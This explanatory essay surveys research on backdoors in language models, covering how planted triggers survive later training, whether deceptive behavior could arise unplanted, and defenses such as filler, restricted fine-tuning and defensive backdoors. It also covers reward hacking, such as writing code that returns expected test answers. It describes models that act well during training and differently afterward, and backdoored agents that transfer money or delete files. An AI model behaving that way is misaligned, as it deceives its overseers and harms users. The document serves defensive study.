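When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the planted examples had been mixed into the earlier training, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. They did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

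*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on backdoors and safety training, provided earlier evidence on model size. Souly and colleagues summarize it as finding that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant the backdoors during pretraining.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviors during pretraining. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. The table shows how often two triggers still produced the planted behavior afterward. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts showed the behavior.

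| Model | Training tokens per parameter | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoors had almost no visible effect on general performance. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models with backdoors averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the model without one. One would expect this if the behavior takes up a tiny part of the network. It also means that a drop in ordinary performance is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

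The success rates look higher than single-attempt rates would. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of 92.7 percent over 32 attempts would require only about 8 percent per attempt. Still, the rates rise substantially with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which would fit the finding that larger models can learn rarer facts.

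Spare capacity is another possible explanation, because later training might overwrite less in a model with more room. But the experiment can't separate spare capacity from size, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, which left the largest with the fewest tokens per parameter. A fairer test would compare models of the same size that had been trained for different lengths of time before the same clean fine-tuning.

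Larger models can also lose hidden behaviors more easily than smaller ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple backdoor had a persistence of up to 91 percent in a model with 0.5 billion parameters after two further rounds of fine-tuning, but only 4 percent in one with 1.5 billion. A second kind of backdoor persisted better in larger models, though it worked only about half the time, and a third persisted almost perfectly at every size. Each comparison used the same model sizes, so the differences must come from how the researchers planted the backdoors. Size alone doesn't predict whether a hidden behavior will survive, and survival is a poor measure of how much unused capacity a model has.

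### Hidden behaviors that nobody planted

Researchers also study planted backdoors as a stand-in for hidden behaviors that might arise on their own. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, describes the worry that an AI system might pay attention to whether it is still in training and behave well during training but differently afterward, with the end of training as the trigger. Hilton points out that current training methods are good at improving average behavior on training inputs but give no strong guarantees about the worst case.

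The analogy is useful for estimating capacity. A system of this kind would need to recognize when training is over, and it might do so with general abilities it had already learned for other purposes. The hidden behavior could then need little extra capacity, as with the rule that switches to German. The experiments with planted documents are less informative about how likely such a behavior is, because training on those documents rewarded the model for learning it.

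A more radical possibility is that the behavior is there before training begins. Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), argues that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply this. The argument has three steps:

1. For any ordinary training set, someone could design a second one that teaches the same behavior on all the ordinary examples and harmful behavior on some other inputs.
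2. If training works by selecting a subnetwork that already exists, a network that can learn from the second set must contain a suitable harmful subnetwork from the start.
3. That subnetwork does as well on the ordinary examples as a harmless one, so ordinary training has no reason to reject it.

Demski first made this argument as an objection to a strong form of the hypothesis because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that the conclusion was wrong.

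One reply is that harmless subnetworks might greatly outnumber deceptive ones and therefore determine what the trained network does. Demski accepted that this could answer the argument if the mathematics supported it. Others expected deceptive subnetworks to be more numerous, but nobody in the discussion counted either kind. Any count would depend on what qualifies as a subnetwork and how much further training it is allowed.

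Another reply is that the second training set might create the harmful behavior instead of uncovering it. This fits the original lottery ticket experiments better, since a winning ticket is a set of weights that still has to be trained to perform a task. Demski agreed that this would ease the concern under the original hypothesis. The reply is less convincing under a stronger version, in which everything a network can learn is already available as a small change to its starting weights. Martinelli and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on the second step, because they suggest that training does more than select a lucky subnetwork.

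In the ten-input classifier, ordinary data never use w₄ to w₁₀, so ordinary training leaves those weights at their random starting values unless it includes a penalty such as weight decay. The classifier therefore has a response to x₄ from the start that nobody chose and no ordinary example would correct. But an arbitrary response to one unusual input is far simpler than a deceptive agent, which would have to recognize its situation and act consistently toward a goal. The example supports the claim that training leaves some behavior undetermined, but it doesn't show that organized harmful behavior is likely.

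Hu and colleagues' control experiment provides a small piece of direct evidence. They gave the prompts containing the triggers to models trained without any planted documents, and none of those models produced the harmful behavior. If the random starting weights contained a subnetwork for that behavior, ordinary training did not bring it out. The experiment tested only one behavior, and it was possible only because the researchers already knew which triggers to try.

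## Filling or shrinking capacity to keep hidden behaviors out

If hidden behaviors need room in a network, a developer might keep them out by filling that room with harmless material, called filler, or by restricting how much the network can learn. A developer could also keep training the network normally until an unused behavior fades, or teach it a harmless behavior to replace the harmful one. Of these methods, teaching a harmless substitute has worked best in experiments, and it doesn't work by using up capacity.

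### Filling the network with random data

Random tokens would make suitable filler, because a network can predict them only by storing them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries 17 bits, so 1.7 billion tokens would fill the model. If training has to repeat each token 1,000 times, as in the tests with invented people, it would process 1.7 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the 15 trillion that developers have used to train models of this size.

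A developer would need only enough filler to occupy the unused capacity, but nobody knows how to measure how much is unused. The last of the capacity would also fill slowly, as it did when Tan and colleagues trained a small model on random tokens.

Filler would also displace useful knowledge. Suppose a full network keeps whatever lowers its total training loss the most per stored bit. Filler appears 1,000 times in training, so each stored bit of it lowers the total loss by 1,000 bits. A fact that appears only 100 times lowers it by 100 bits per stored bit, so the network would drop that fact to make room for filler.

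A planted behavior could be harder to displace than the fact. By the previous section's rough estimate, each document that teaches a model to produce gibberish saves about 20 bits for every bit needed to store the rule, so 250 documents save about 5,000 bits per bit stored. To match that, each random token would have to appear 5,000 times, for a total of 8.5 trillion presentations. Each document the attacker added would require the developer to add another 34 billion presentations.

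Even a network full of filler could fit in a small behavior by displacing very little of it. A rank-1 change to one weight matrix takes about a millionth of the weights, which could otherwise hold about 1,700 of the 1.7 billion random tokens. Losing those tokens would not affect anything a user cares about.

No published experiment seems to have tested filler as a defense. The closest evidence on learning speed comes from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), which compares two kinds of altered number sequences. In one, random noise shifted some numbers up or down by 1. In the other, a backdoor trigger made the rest of the sequence repeat a fixed number. Models needed more passes through the data to memorize the noise than to learn the backdoor. This is expected, because one rule covers every backdoor example, while the model has to store each piece of noise separately. Filler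 would therefore be harder to learn than the behavior it is meant to keep out.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is impossible when a classifier's memorization capacity is zero. But that capacity depends on which unusual inputs the classifier could still label freely, not on how many bits are unused. Suppose a developer adds filler to the ten-input classifier, whose ordinary scores lie between −10 and 10. The filler teaches it to answer yes when x₄ or x₅ is set to 1 by itself, so w₄ and w₅ must both exceed 10. An attacker can no longer force a no by setting just one of them to 1. But setting x₄ to 1 and x₅ to −1 together changes the score by w₄ − w₅, which can still take any value, so the attacker can still choose the answer for that combination. If w₄ is 20 and w₅ is 120, for example, the score falls by 100 and the answer is always no. Filler would have to cover combinations of unusual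 inputs as well as each input by itself, and a language model has far too many combinations to cover.

### Waiting for unused behaviors to fade

Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, argues that pretraining tends to remove hidden behaviors by itself, because it gives feedback on every token and weakens any part of the network that worsens its predictions. Suppose a network is disposed to do B but imitates A. While it is still learning the imitation, it will sometimes do B instead, and training will weaken the parts responsible. Unless training repeatedly rewards B, B atrophies and its weights go to something more useful. Dearnaley concludes that pretraining could not produce a behavior that appears only after release, although a model can learn deceit by imitating deceitful people in its training text.

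The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where feedback is sparse and sometimes rewards the wrong behavior. Training may credit a deceptive strategy for successes without penalizing it for failures. The strategy can also draw on deceptive abilities that the model already learned from human text. Dearnaley therefore suggests finding the parts of the pretrained model that are active during deceit and checking them repeatedly during later training. If they become more active when they should not, the developer should abandon the run, because training against the warning sign might only teach the model to deceive in less recognizable ways.

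A behavior with a precise trigger may not fade in this way, because ordinary inputs don't set it off and so training doesn't correct it. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would still slowly weaken it. With a learning rate of 0.00003 and a typical decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks an otherwise unused weight by 3 parts in a million, so halving the weight takes about 230,000 steps. Training can also damage the behavior by changing weights that it shares with ordinary abilities.

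Planted backdoors can test whether a behavior fades once training stops rewarding it, but not whether it would have formed without examples that reward it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues reported planting up to eight backdoors in each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers then trained some copies on clean text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. This test was very short compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

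How quickly a backdoor fades depends heavily on its trigger. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) taught models to give abusive answers when a prompt contained a trigger, then fine-tuned them for five passes over 128 clean examples. The table shows how often the triggers produced abusive answers.

| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
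| A rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 60.6% | 7.3% |

The writing-style trigger may have faded because it overlaps with the style of ordinary prompts, so the clean examples corrected it directly. The other triggers barely weakened in Llama 2. But in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, clean-up training almost completely removed a simple backdoor from models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, though not one with an optimized trigger.

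A backdoor that stops working may still be in the weights. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers that several existing defenses appeared to have cleaned and briefly retrained them on data with a few poisoned examples. In most cases, the backdoors again worked more than 80 percent of the time. Networks that had never had a backdoor resisted the same retraining, so the "cleaned" ones must have kept some trace of theirs. Even these deliberate attempts at removal had not led training to reuse all the weights involved. The result resembles that of the fine-tuning experiments in which models recovered facts they seemed to have forgotten.

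The paper also proposes that, to remove a backdoor completely, the new training must affect the same internal responses as the backdoor without changing those that underlie ordinary abilities. There is no particular reason to expect training on ordinary text to meet this condition. Atrophy is therefore more plausible for a behavior that sometimes appears in training than for one that only a rare trigger activates.

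### Restricting what fine-tuning can learn

If a network learns its main task before it learns a trigger, a developer might restrict training enough that the network learns only the task. Zhu, Qin and colleagues observed this order in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), where they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on poisoned data. The model learned patterns shared by most examples first and the attacker's trigger later.

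Ordinary adapters did not restrict learning enough to keep the trigger out. The researchers therefore generated all of an adapter's weights from a short list of numbers:

adapter weights = P₂ σ(P₁e)

Here e is a list of adjustable numbers, P₁ reduces it to a few numbers (the bottleneck), σ is an activation function, and P₂ expands the result into the full set of adapter weights. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 97.15 to 8.11 percent. Accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.51 to 93.68 percent.

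However, the bottleneck limits the final weights less than it seems to, because training also adjusts P₂. Suppose the bottleneck holds a single number, 0.5. Training can produce an adapter weight of 0.3 by setting the corresponding entry of P₂ to 0.6, and it can set every other weight the same way. A narrow bottleneck probably slows learning without ruling out any solution.

Other results in the study support this interpretation. Training all of RoBERTa's weights for one or two passes instead of ten, or with a lower learning rate, also kept out most backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Neither change reduces the number of trainable weights. The defense seems to depend on stopping training before the model has fitted the rare examples, so it may also keep out rare but useful information. It can fail when the trigger is easy to learn, as it did when the attacker rewrote news stories into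 a particular sentence structure.

Reducing an adapter's rank restricts the changes it can make. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples. The attack worked 52.8 percent of the time at rank 8, averaged over three runs, and always worked at ranks 16 and 32. The rank-8 adapters still learned the intended task. But a backdoor that works half the time is still a risk, and an attacker might make up for the lower rank with more examples. A simple backdoor may need only a rank-1 change, so rank 8 probably made the backdoor harder to learn rather than leaving too little space for it.

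Low-rank fine-tuning also has a drawback when the poisoned data are meant to make a model generally worse instead of planting a trigger. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30 percent, but lost more accuracy to poisoning without a trigger. That gap in accuracy loss widened as the share of poisoned examples grew.

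Restricting fine-tuning can also protect a backdoor already in the model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training often leaves such backdoors working, partly because the pretrained models it tested already did fairly well on the new task, so fine-tuning had little to change. A modified form of LoRA cut the success rate of attacks that had worked almost every time to between a few percent and roughly the low teens, with little change in accuracy.

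There is less reason to expect that starting with a smaller model would help, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor barely depended on model size.

### Defensive backdoors

A developer can also plant a backdoor that makes the network behave correctly. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, search the training data for images that an attacker may have altered. They stamp a small dark square in the corner of these images and replace the labels with estimates of the correct ones. The network learns to ignore the attacker's trigger when the stamp is present. In use, a program stamps every image before it reaches the network.

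The attacker's backdoor remains and works if someone leaves out the stamp. The network has therefore learned two hidden behaviors instead of one. The defense worked slightly better in a larger network, and the researchers suggest that the extra capacity helped the network learn the second backdoor. If so, the defense benefits from spare capacity and does not eliminate it.

The defense can fail if the search finds too few of the poisoned images. When an attacker poisoned 20 percent of the training images and the developer marked only 1 percent as suspicious, one attack still worked 79 percent of the time.

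In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) avoid the search by starting from a small set of images known to be clean. They add a defensive trigger to copies of these images and raise each label by 1, so an image from class 3 gets the label 4. After training, a program adds the trigger to every input image and subtracts 1 from the network's answer. The trigger uses a brightness value outside the normal range, which an attacker cannot reproduce in an ordinary image. Noise and repetition during training strengthen the defensive backdoor, so it usually determines the answer even when the image also contains the attacker's trigger.

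Trap and replace, a method from Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, tries to control where the network learns the backdoor:

1. Divide an image classifier into a large first part and a small final part, called the head.
2. Train both on the poisoned data, while also training the first part to preserve enough information to reconstruct each image.
3. Discard the head and train a new one on a small set of clean images, leaving the first part unchanged.

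The reconstruction task discourages the first part from replacing an image's real content with a signal for the trigger. The head has no such protection, so it tends to learn the backdoor instead.

The table shows average results on a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The studies used different networks and attacks, so the rows are not a direct comparison of the methods.

| Defense | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
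|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp on suspicious images | 99.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| Defensive trigger with shifted labels | 95.0% | 0.7% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Trap and replace | 98.0% | 4.8% | 88.5% | 82.9% |

How well trap and replace worked depended on the size of the head. With a one-layer head, four attacks still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a head this small can't hold the backdoor. With three layers, the same attacks worked 1 to 13 percent of the time. Five layers gave similar protection, but accuracy fell to about 75 percent because there were too few clean images to retrain such a large head.

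Trap and replace also tests filler indirectly, because reconstructing images gives most of the network extra work. In a separate test, the researchers added the reconstruction task but kept the original head. They used four attacks, two of which were not in the head-size test, and the attacks still worked 92 to 100 percent of the time. The extra work affected where the network learned the backdoor but did not keep it out. The researchers did not measure how much capacity the reconstruction task used, so this result does not rule out a stronger effect from filler.

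### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Developers can remove an unknown backdoor from a language model by planting backdoors of their own and then training the model to ignore them. Kim and Lee added four triggers of their own to the poisoned training data, each followed by a meaningless string of words. They then trained the models to answer normally when these defensive triggers appeared, using the same 128 clean examples as in the table above. Afterward, the attackers' triggers produced abusive answers less than 1 percent of the time in both models. Kim and Lee argue that the model learns a shared internal representation for all the triggers, so breaking the link between the defensive triggers and their responses breaks the others too. In Qwen3-8B, the share of good answers to ordinary prompts fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related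 method that links defensive triggers to safe outputs.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on versions of Qwen3-8B that could use software tools and already had a hidden backdoor that made them do things like transfer money or delete files. They planted a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and response. This was enough to erase the original backdoor in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defensive backdoor's response.

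Removing the defensive backdoor then eliminated most of the remaining harmful behavior. When the researchers trained the model to continue the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs.

The original backdoor survived intact only when its trigger and the defensive backdoor's trigger were of different types. Two place names count as the same type, for example, as do two languages. This is evidence against the idea that the defensive backdoor works by taking up the original's storage space, because then it should not matter much what the two have in common. In one model that the researchers examined after treatment, the intermediate layers also kept some information about the original trigger, although the model no longer acted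 on it.

Similarity between backdoors also mattered in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, as did removing the triggers for writing in capitals or lowercase. Removing a trigger for the sentence "My name is Bob" left the French one almost unchanged. Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. A defender who knows nothing about a hidden backdoor cannot easily tell whether the practice backdoor is similar enough to it.

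Backdoors were also harder to remove when a model contained several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, a new defensive backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them. But when they used the known trigger of one original backdoor to remove it, the success rates of the others were below 5 percent in 52 of 60 measurements.

### A harmless motive for reward hacking

A similar idea applies to harmful tendencies that training rewards by accident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by writing a program that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the high score, which may include broader tendencies such as deceiving people or seeking power.

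*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (Anders and Alex, Redwood Research, 2026) proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, the model be given a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking. The model would learn to aim only for a high score on its current task. This is called a spillway motivation, after the channels that carry excess water safely past a dam. Training that rewards hacking should then strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Once the model is in use, its instructions would state that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, so the motive should stop affecting its behavior.

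The proposal is related to inoculation prompting, in which training instructions permit or request hacking so that the model does not learn to hack without such instructions. A spillway motivation changes what the model has learned by the time reinforcement learning starts, so developers could use both methods.

The first results appear in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about a fictional model with a spillway motivation, then on example answers to 200 programming problems in which an assistant reasoned from that motivation and hacked. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 93 problems, each with an incorrect test, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The table shows how often the model hacked afterward, when its instructions no longer encouraged hacking.

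| Training | Hacking in later tests |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with example answers | about 10% |
| Spillway, without example answers | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt describing the exact hack | about 0% |

The comparison favors the spillway method because only the spillway models received extra training before reinforcement learning. The example answers also contained the same type of hack that the model later learned. The model already hacked about 40 percent of the time when reinforcement learning began, so it had less left to learn. The evaluation used only ten new problems. The model hacked even when the tests were correct and an honest solution would have earned the full score, so it had not learned exactly the intended motive.

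A harmless substitute could also encourage the behavior it is meant to contain. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on minor reward hacking made them more likely to hack in situations that involved serious harm and evading oversight. Anders and Alex hope to prevent this by changing what the model associates with hacking, but they acknowledge that a spillway might increase hacking during training and displace better motives. The spillway would also fail if the model learned to hack out of habit, because promising it a maximum score would then make no difference.

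Trap-and-replace and the spillway proposal both depend on how training assigns credit. Once one part or tendency of a network produces the rewarded output, little error or missed reward remains to strengthen another, so a harmful behavior can fail to develop even if the network has plenty of room for it. Defensive triggers also compete with the harmful behavior to determine the output, but both can remain in the weights.

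### Timing and what the developer must know

None of these strategies requires the developer to know the exact trigger, but they make different assumptions about when the behavior arises and what else the developer knows.

| Strategy | When it has to act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Before the behavior forms | An estimate of the unused capacity |
| Further training | After the behavior forms | Inputs that affect the weights behind the behavior |
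| Restricted fine-tuning | While the model trains on poisoned data | A trigger that is harder to learn than the task |
| Stamp on suspicious images | While the model trains on poisoned data | A way to find some of the poisoned images |
| Defensive trigger, or trap and replace | While the model trains on poisoned data | Some clean examples |
| Planting and removing a backdoor | During poisoned training or afterward | A defensive backdoor similar enough to the unknown one |
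| Spillway motivation | Before reinforcement learning | Knowledge of the kind of behavior that training may reward |

For a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model, filler or restricted fine-tuning would come too late to keep out a behavior the model learned in pretraining. Trap and replace requires the original poisoned data, which the developer may not have. The developer could still plant and remove a backdoor, but could not confirm that this had worked without knowing at least some of the original triggers.

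The evidence is also weaker for hidden behaviors that nobody planted. Most of the experiments used simple triggers chosen by the researchers, so they could measure whether each defense worked. The spillway proposal addresses a tendency that can develop without an attacker, but it relies on a harmless motive earning the reward that the tendency would otherwise earn during reinforcement learning. A behavior that stays dormant until after release earns no such reward, so the proposal doesn't address it.
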